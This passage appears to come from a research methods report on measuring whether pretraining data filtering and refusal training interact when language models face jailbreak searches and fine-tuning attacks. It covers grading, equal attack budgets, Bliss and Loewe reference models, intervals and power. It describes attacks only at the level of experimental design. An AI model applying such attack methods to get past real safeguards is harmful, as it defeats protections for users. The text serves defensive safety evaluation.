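Even a single grader can give different verdicts on the same response. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated identical grading requests, the verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7% of pairs. They graded each distinct response five times, took the majority verdict and gave identical responses the same label. The laboratory should do the same, and have subject experts check a random sample from every arm without knowing which arm it came from.

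The experiment should measure false refusals separately, because a model that refuses everything has a harm rate of zero. The test should include everyday requests and harmless questions close to the dangerous subject. Sam and colleagues sorted responses to harmless requests into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. Separating unhelpful answers from refusals is especially useful here because a filtered model may try to answer a legitimate biology question and get it wrong.

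### Equal effort against every arm

The laboratory should attack each arm as a complete system, with the same requests, number of candidate prompts and number of repeated searches.

Equal attack effort is especially important for the baseline. Suppose the true harm rates are 60% with neither safeguard, 30% with each alone and 15% with both, which matches the Bliss model's prediction. If a weaker attack on the unprotected model succeeds only 50% of the time, the prediction rises to 18% and the 15% looks like synergy. The experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed had this imbalance. The laboratory can avoid it by running an equally long search from the same pool of starting prompts against every arm, including the unprotected one.

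Each search also needs its own random seed. In an earlier version of their work, Alotaibi and Ahmed used the same sequence of random choices for different safeguards. When two safeguards neither blocked a prompt nor influenced the search, the same attack ran against both, so they appeared to fail together.

The laboratory should give each arm the same budget for tuning the attack, rather than the same attack settings, because identical settings can make the comparison unfair. When Rathi and Radford trained models further to restore their medical ability, they chose for each model the learning rate that restored it in the fewest steps. A single learning rate might have suited the unfiltered model and made the filtered ones look more resistant to the attack than they were.

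The experiment should separately analyze attacks that use prompts, further training, or information supplied in the prompt, because pooling them can make filtering and refusal training appear synergistic when they are not.

### A cheaper pilot

A laboratory could try much of this without pretraining anything, because O'Brien and colleagues released their unfiltered model along with several filtered ones. The mildest filter removed 0.94% of documents in the main stage of pretraining, and the strictest removed 8.42%. Applying four levels of refusal training to each of four released models would give a grid of 16 models. The released models aren't chatbots, but about a fifth of the text in their final training stage was instructions and answers or similar material, which should help with chat training.

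The pilot would show whether the grading works, how harm falls as refusal examples increase, and whether the sham control behaves as expected. It would also give a first estimate of the interaction ratio.

The laboratory might need easier questions, because the models' knowledge is limited. By the guessing formula, the unfiltered model, with an accuracy of 43.0%, knows about 24% of the answers, and the model with the strict filter, with an accuracy of 35.4%, knows about 14%. If refusal training halved the harm, Bliss would predict a combined harm rate of only about 7%. The true rates would probably be lower, because writing out a usable answer is harder than recognising one among four options.

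The pilot couldn't answer the main question, even with good measurements. Each filter has only one pretraining run, so a difference between two models could come from chance variation in training. The filters differ in kind as well as strength, which rules out a proper dose-response curve. All of them remove whole documents, so the pilot can't test token replacement, the only method that made refusal training more effective in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

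An intermediate experiment could address the dose problem. O'Brien and colleagues also released models from before the final training stage, which used 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. A laboratory could take the strictly filtered one and repeat the final stage four times, restoring a different share of the flagged text each time. Each repeat would take about 1,400 processor-hours, so all four would take a little over a third of the processor-hours of one full run. The experiment would test only the effect of dangerous text introduced late in training, whereas an unfiltered model is trained on such text throughout.

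## Testing the result against each reference model

Suppose a laboratory tests each of the four arms on its own random sample of 1,000 prompts. It counts 400 harmful answers with neither safeguard, 200 with filtering alone, 100 with refusal training alone and 30 with both. The harm rates are h0 = 40%, hF = 20%, hR = 10% and hFR = 3%.

HSA predicts 10% for the pair and Bliss predicts 5%, so the measured 3% looks like synergy under both. But 3% is only 30 of the 1,000 prompts, and another 1,000 might easily have produced 24 or 37. The laboratory has to work out whether chance could explain the gap.

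### The interaction ratio and its interval

The interaction ratio is 3 × 40 / (20 × 10) = 0.6, so the pair lets through 60% of the harm that Bliss predicts. Its uncertainty is easier to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where the multiplication becomes addition:

ln(ratio) = ln hFR + ln h0 − ln hF − ln hR = −0.51

A harm rate h from n independent prompts has a variance of h(1 − h)/n. A small change in h changes ln h by that amount divided by h, so the variance of ln h is the variance of h divided by h²:

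variance of ln h = (1 − h)/(n × h)

| Arm | Harmful answers | Variance of the log rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 400 | 0.0015 |
| Filtering alone | 200 | 0.0040 |
| Refusal training alone | 100 | 0.0090 |
| Both | 30 | 0.0323 |
| Total | | 0.0468 |

The four variances add, even for the subtracted terms, because errors in separate samples are independent. The standard error is the square root of 0.0468, or about 0.22. The 95% interval for the logarithm is −0.51 ± 1.96 × 0.22, which converts back to a ratio between 0.39 and 0.92. The interval excludes 1, the value for no interaction, so the result counts as statistically significant Bliss synergy (p = 0.018), but its upper end is close to 1.

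Relative risks (each arm's harm rate divided by h0) are not independent, because they all use the same baseline measurement. *The Epidemiologic Comparison of Two Correlated Relative Risks* therefore subtracts a covariance when comparing two treatments with one control group. The four-term formula avoids the problem by counting h0 once.

### How many prompts the test needs

With 300 prompts per arm and the same harm rates, the standard error rises to 0.40 and the interval runs from 0.28 to 1.30, so the laboratory couldn't rule out independence or even mild antagonism.

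To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses this multiple to state the smallest change in a model's behaviour that its tests can reliably detect. Here, a true ratio of 0.6 is 0.51 from zero on the log scale, so the standard error has to be at most 0.51/2.8 = 0.18, which takes about 1,400 prompts per arm. With 1,000 prompts per arm, the chance of detecting that ratio is only about 65%.

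Detecting a weaker interaction takes far more data. If the true ratio is 0.8, the laboratory needs about 6,100 prompts per arm, compared with about 90 per arm to show that filtering alone reduces harm from 40% to 20%. An experiment large enough to show that each safeguard works can therefore be much too small to show whether they interact. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) reports the same weakness in medical trials that test two treatments alone and together. These trials often have too few patients to detect an interaction, and most researchers choose the design because it requires fewer patients, rather than to study interactions.

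The laboratory can gain some power by moving prompts to the combined arm, which contributes about 70% of the variance because harmful answers are rarest there. Dividing the same 4,000 prompts into roughly 410, 670, 1,010 and 1,910, in the order of the table, lowers the standard error from 0.22 to 0.19 and raises the power to about 77%.

### Testing HSA

To show HSA synergy, a tester has to show that the pair beats each safeguard used alone. *Testing Whether an Identified Treatment Is Best* (Laska and Meisner, 1989) calls this the *min test*. The tester compares the combination with each single treatment and uses the smaller of the two test statistics.

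The pair's harm rate is 7 percentage points (6.4 standard errors) below that of refusal training and 17 points (12.4 standard errors) below that of filtering. Even the smaller gap is far beyond the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, and it would still be 3.5 with 300 prompts per arm. The data are therefore decisive against HSA. They are only moderately strong against Bliss, partly because Bliss sets a lower harm rate for the pair to beat and partly because its prediction depends on three measured rates, while HSA's depends on one.

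The lower of two noisy rates tends to be too low, so using the better safeguard's measured harm rate as the HSA prediction biases the comparison against the pair. Suppose filtering, refusal training and the pair all have a true harm rate of 10%. With 1,000 prompts per arm, the lower of the two single-safeguard measurements will average about 9.5%, so the pair will look about half a percentage point worse on average, though it is equally good. This raises the false-alarm risk of a standard one-sided test for antagonism from 2.5% to about 4.5%.

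The min test has no such problem when used to claim synergy. In this example it is overly conservative, because a false claim would require the pair to beat both safeguards by luck, which happens only about 0.5% of the time. To estimate the gap between the pair and the better safeguard, a laboratory can choose that safeguard in a pilot and measure it again on new prompts.

Choosing the best of several combinations causes the opposite error, exaggerating synergy. Kaplan's work shows how large this effect might be. In a preliminary run, harmful training reduced a model's score on one of seven kinds of behaviour by about 18 points. He chose that behaviour for further study because the shift was so clear, and found a drop of 12 points when he tested it with new questions he had written. The preliminary estimate was very imprecise, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

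### The regression scale fixes the null

Many researchers would analyse the four arms with a regression that has a term for filtering, a term for refusal training and an interaction term for the combination. The interaction term measures how far the combined result departs from what the other terms predict, and that prediction depends on the scale.

| Regression | Prediction for the pair | Estimated interaction | 95% interval | Verdict |
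|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (harm rate) | −10% | +13 points | +9 to +17 points | Antagonism |
| Log-risk (logarithm of the harm rate) | 5% | ratio of 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.92 | Synergy |
| Logistic (logarithm of the odds) | 4% | ratio of 0.74 | 0.47 to 1.18 | Inconclusive |

The linear model tests whether the two safeguards' effects simply add up, which predicts an impossible −10% here. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* uses this standard for factors that protect against disease, and the standard makes sense for estimating how many cases a health programme would prevent. It doesn't suit two safeguards this strong, because no result could match the prediction.

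The log-risk model tests Bliss, and its interaction term converts directly to the interaction ratio. A convenient way to fit the model is Poisson regression with a log link and standard errors corrected for a yes-or-no outcome, as in *Synergy and Attenuation of Work-Related Factors in Musculoskeletal Disorders*.

The logistic model tests a null that is neither Bliss nor simple addition. It works with odds, the number of harmful answers divided by the number of harmless ones. The odds are 40/60 with neither safeguard, 20/80 with filtering and 10/90 with refusal training. If each safeguard multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the other is present, the odds for the pair are

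(20/80) × (10/90) / (40/60) = 1/24

That is one harmful answer for every 24 harmless ones, or 4%.

When harm is rare, odds and rates are almost equal, and the logistic model is a good approximation to Bliss. But a good interaction experiment needs a high baseline harm rate, and the two models differ most when that rate is high. If the baseline is 80% and each safeguard alone halves it, Bliss predicts 20% for the combination and the logistic model predicts 10%. A measured rate of 15% would be synergy under Bliss but antagonism under the logistic model.

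Walter and Belo note that if two treatments do not interact on one scale, they must interact on another, unless one of them has no effect. The choice of scale therefore has to depend on the research question. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on child development, argues that a multiplicative model suits a mechanism that works in successive stages. A harmful answer likewise requires the AI model to have learned the material and then to comply with the request, which favours the log-risk model.

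Researchers also use the same names for different quantities. The study of musculoskeletal disorders uses logistic models to test what it calls multiplicative interaction, while Walter and Belo use the term for ratios of risks. The ecological study *Gene‐to‐Population Level Responses to Multiple Stressors on the Rocky Shore* uses the name "interaction ratio" for both log and logistic models. A report on safeguards should therefore give all four harm rates, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

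Regression can also account for prompts of mixed difficulty if the model includes a term for each group of prompts and terms that let each safeguard's effect differ between groups. The group terms alone aren't enough, because the false antagonism arises because both safeguards are weaker on the same prompts.

### Using the same prompts in every arm

A laboratory usually gives all four arms the same prompts, which makes the harm rates rise and fall together. Much of that shared variation cancels when the tester divides one rate by another.

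Using the same prompts in every test can make the estimate much more precise. Suppose every prompt that gets past the pair also gets past each safeguard alone, every prompt that gets past one safeguard also succeeds against the unprotected model, and 5% of prompts get past both safeguards when each is tested alone. With 1,000 shared prompts, the standard error falls from 0.22 to 0.14, and the interval narrows to between 0.45 and 0.80. This is a favourable case, because real attempts also depend on luck.

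The simplest way to calculate the interval is a *bootstrap*. The tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping all four results for each prompt drawn, then calculates the interaction ratio. The tester repeats this thousands of times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the ratios.

The bootstrap needs to resample all rewordings of a request together. Kaplan had another language model write six versions of most of his questions, so he resampled whole questions rather than individual versions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals (2024)* gives formulas for such clustered data, with and without pairing, as an alternative to the bootstrap. Ignoring the clustering makes the sample look much larger than it is. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated that the choice of request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded, and two runs of the attack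 on the same requests had a correlation of 0.62. At that correlation, attacking 100 requests ten times each measures one arm's harm rate about as precisely as attacking 150 different requests once.

For HSA, the paired test is McNemar's, which uses only the prompts on which two arms differ. Alotaibi and Ahmed used it to check whether their perturbation aggregator reduced harm. Out of 300 attempts, 43 succeeded only without the aggregator and 15 only with it, giving p = 0.0003. Treating the arms as independent would have given about 0.01. However, they counted the three attempts on each request as separate evidence, so the p-value is probably somewhat too small.

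Tools for planning such experiments are mostly designed for comparing two models. *evalci* (2026), a software library, can simulate two models that tend to fail the same items and report the chance of detecting a gap between them. A test of interaction has four arms, so the laboratory would have to write a similar simulation using correlations from a pilot.

### Training runs as the unit of replication

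Testing more prompts helps estimate the harm rates of four particular models more precisely, but it can't show whether another filtered model would behave the same way. Two pretraining runs on identical data can differ by chance, so the pretraining run is the unit of replication for a claim about filtering in general.

Each pretraining run supplies two arms, so the laboratory can divide the run's harm rate after refusal training by its rate before. If chance made one run more harmful by the same factor in both arms, that factor cancels. The interaction ratio is the geometric mean of these ratios for the filtered runs divided by the geometric mean for the unfiltered runs.

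Suppose the laboratory can afford three runs of each kind. The results below are invented.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm left by refusal training, unfiltered models | 20% | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| Harm left by refusal training, filtered models | 12% | 15% | 19% | 15% |

The ratio is again 0.60, and refusal training worked better on every filtered model than on any unfiltered one. But the 95% interval from a t-test on the logarithms runs from 0.36 to 1.01, so it narrowly includes 1, the ratio expected under independence. The laboratory has only three runs of each kind from which to estimate the variation between runs, so the multiplier for the interval rises from 1.96 to 2.78.

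Demidenko and Miller give a real example of almost the same size in *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence*. Two drugs together left fewer breast cancer cells alive than Bliss predicted, by a factor of 1.65, which is an interaction ratio of 0.61. The experiment had only three replicates per group, and the result was not significant (p = 0.129). They criticise software that averages the replicates before looking for synergy, because averaging discards the variation needed to test for it.

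Repeating only the refusal training with new random seeds takes much less compute than repeating pretraining, but it measures a different source of random variation. Makariadou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Synergy detection*, make a similar distinction in drug experiments that use cells from human donors. They advise against treating donors as ordinary replicates. They repeat the experiment within each donor and analyse the donors separately, and they are exploring ways to pool the results. A pretrained model corresponds to a donor, and each refusal training run corresponds to a repeat within that donor.

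In Kaplan's fine-tuning runs, two models trained on the same harmful data with different seeds shifted by 12.1 and 12.4 points, which is some evidence that fine-tuning results vary little between seeds. Pretraining results may vary more. A laboratory with one filtered and one unfiltered pretraining run can't estimate that variation, so its conclusion should be limited to the models it trained.

### Grader error and rates near zero

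A grader that misses the same share of harmful answers in every arm leaves the interaction ratio unchanged, but false positives don't cancel in this way. For a grader that detects a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones,

measured rate = f + (s − f) × true rate

Suppose s is 100% and f is 2%. True rates of 40%, 20%, 10% and 3% are then measured as 41.2%, 21.6%, 11.8% and 4.9%, and the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.80. Most of the apparent synergy disappears because false positives make up about 40% of the harmful answers recorded for the pair. If the safeguards were independent, the ratio measured with the same grader would be 1.12, which would indicate mild antagonism.

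The laboratory can estimate f and s from responses that experts have labelled, then solve the formula for the true rate in each arm. It should also resample the expert labels in the bootstrap so that the interval reflects uncertainty about the grader. Kaplan's classifier gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies twice, but this does not show that the labels were correct, because a grader can repeat the same mistake every time.

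When the combined arm produces no harmful answers, the logarithm is undefined, so the usual interval can't be calculated. Zero harmful answers in 1,000 prompts still gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the true harm rate. This result is overwhelming evidence of synergy if Bliss predicts a harm rate of 5%, but it is uninformative if Bliss predicts 0.2%, because independent safeguards would then produce zero harmful answers about 13% of the time.

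Some testers add half a harmful answer to every arm to avoid a count of zero, but the ratio then depends heavily on that choice. An exact confidence interval for the combined arm is better. Correlations are just as unstable when harmful answers are rare. For Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model, which let through 3% of attacks, the correlation between repeated runs was 0.66 for two pairs of runs and 0.31 for the third.

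### Testing a Loewe surface

The four harm rates can't give a Loewe verdict, because the prediction depends on the whole dose-response curve of each safeguard. Suppose both safeguards follow Hill curves with the same coefficient n and can remove all harm at a high enough dose. Filtering removes 50% of harm, so its dose is 1 in units of its own half-effect dose. Refusal training removes 75%, so its dose is the nth root of 3 in the same kind of units. The curves have the same shape, so the doses can be added:

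predicted hFR = 40% / (1 + uⁿ), where u = 1 + 3^(1/n)

This gives 8.0% if n is 1, 4.7% if n is 2 and 2.6% if n is 3. The measured 3% would count as synergy in the first two cases and as slight antagonism in the third.

A laboratory with several doses of each safeguard can estimate the curves. Makariadou and colleagues fit a curve to each drug, predict the effect of every mixture, and compare the predictions with the measurements. They then repeat the calculation on resampled data to see how much the predictions vary. Adapted to safeguards, the procedure has four steps:

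1. Fit a dose-response curve to each safeguard's single arms, using the same baseline harm rate for both.
2. Solve Loewe's equation for each mixture to get a predicted harm rate.
3. Resample the prompts, refit both curves and solve the equation again, at least 1,000 times. If there are enough pretraining runs, resample those too.
4. For each mixture, take the ratio of measured to predicted harm in every repetition. The middle 95% of these ratios form the interval.

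Skipping the third step can change the conclusion. Suppose the fitted n is 2, with a standard error of 0.4, and the ratio of measured to predicted harm is 3/4.7 = 0.63. If the tester treats the curves as exact, the interval is 0.45 to 0.90, which looks like synergy. Including the uncertainty in n widens the interval to between 0.36 and 1.13, so the result is inconclusive. Demidenko and Miller raise the same problem with the combination index, which researchers often report without allowing for errors in the single-drug curves.

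Makariadou and colleagues recommend seven doses of each drug, two on each flat end of the curve and three on the slope, and at least four replicates. The 16-model grid falls well short of that, with only three filtering levels above zero. Resampling prompts would still produce an interval, but the interval wouldn't account for the risk that the fitted curve has the wrong shape.

The grid also has nine mixtures. If the laboratory tests each at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. To reduce that chance, the laboratory can choose one mixture in advance for the main test or correct for testing all nine. Makariadou and colleagues consider synergy more convincing when it appears at neighbouring doses than at a single point.

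A single test can also cover a whole series of mixtures. In *Evidence for Dose-Additive Effects of Pyrethroids on Motor Activity in Rats*, researchers mixed insecticides in a fixed ratio and varied the total dose. They fitted one model in which Loewe additivity determined the mixture's curve and another in which the mixture had its own curve, then used an F-test to check whether the second fitted significantly better. This replaces nine separate tests with one for that ratio.

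One can also add a synergy parameter to Loewe's equation and test whether it differs from zero. *Additive Dose Response Models* points out that in the usual version, any nonzero value also changes the predicted effects of the single agents. Scoring the gap between the data and the unmodified Loewe surface avoids this problem.

### Claiming that there is no interaction

Failing to find an interaction doesn't show that there is none. The 300-prompt interval of 0.28 to 1.30 is compatible with independence, but also with a pair of mitigations that lets through less than a third of the harm Bliss predicts.

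To support a claim of no interaction, the laboratory needs an *equivalence test*. It decides in advance which ratios are too close to 1 to matter, such as 0.8 to 1.25, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% interval falls within that range. Kaplan explains that the interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test checks each end separately at the 5% level.

Stork, Gennings and colleagues (2006) developed equivalence tests for chemical mixtures in *Testing for Additivity at Select Mixture Groups of Interest*. Toxicologists often assume that low doses of chemicals add up. With an equivalence test, they have to supply evidence for that assumption. Developers make a similar assumption, Bliss independence, when they multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards.

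Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. Suppose the pair's harm rate had been exactly 5%, giving a ratio of 1. With 1,000 prompts per arm, the 90% interval would be 0.74 to 1.35, too wide to claim equivalence. An 80% chance of showing equivalence would require about 5,800 prompts per arm, even if the safeguards were perfectly independent. The rocky shore study used a much narrower range of 0.95 to 1.05, though only to flag mild interactions. Testing for equivalence within that range would require over 100,000 prompts per arm.

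### Verdicts on the example

The table gives the results for the original experiment, with 1,000 separate prompts per arm and an accurate grader. The Loewe row uses the hypothetical curves, with n estimated at 2 (standard error 0.4). The intervals include uncertainty from the sampling of prompts and, in the Loewe row, from the estimate of n, but not from variation between training runs.

| Reference model | Predicted harm rate | Measured 3% divided by prediction | 95% interval | Verdict |
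|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSA | 10% | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.45 | Synergy, decisive |
| Bliss | 5% | 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.92 | Synergy, moderately strong evidence |
| Loewe | 4.7% | 0.63 | 0.36 to 1.13 | Inconclusive |
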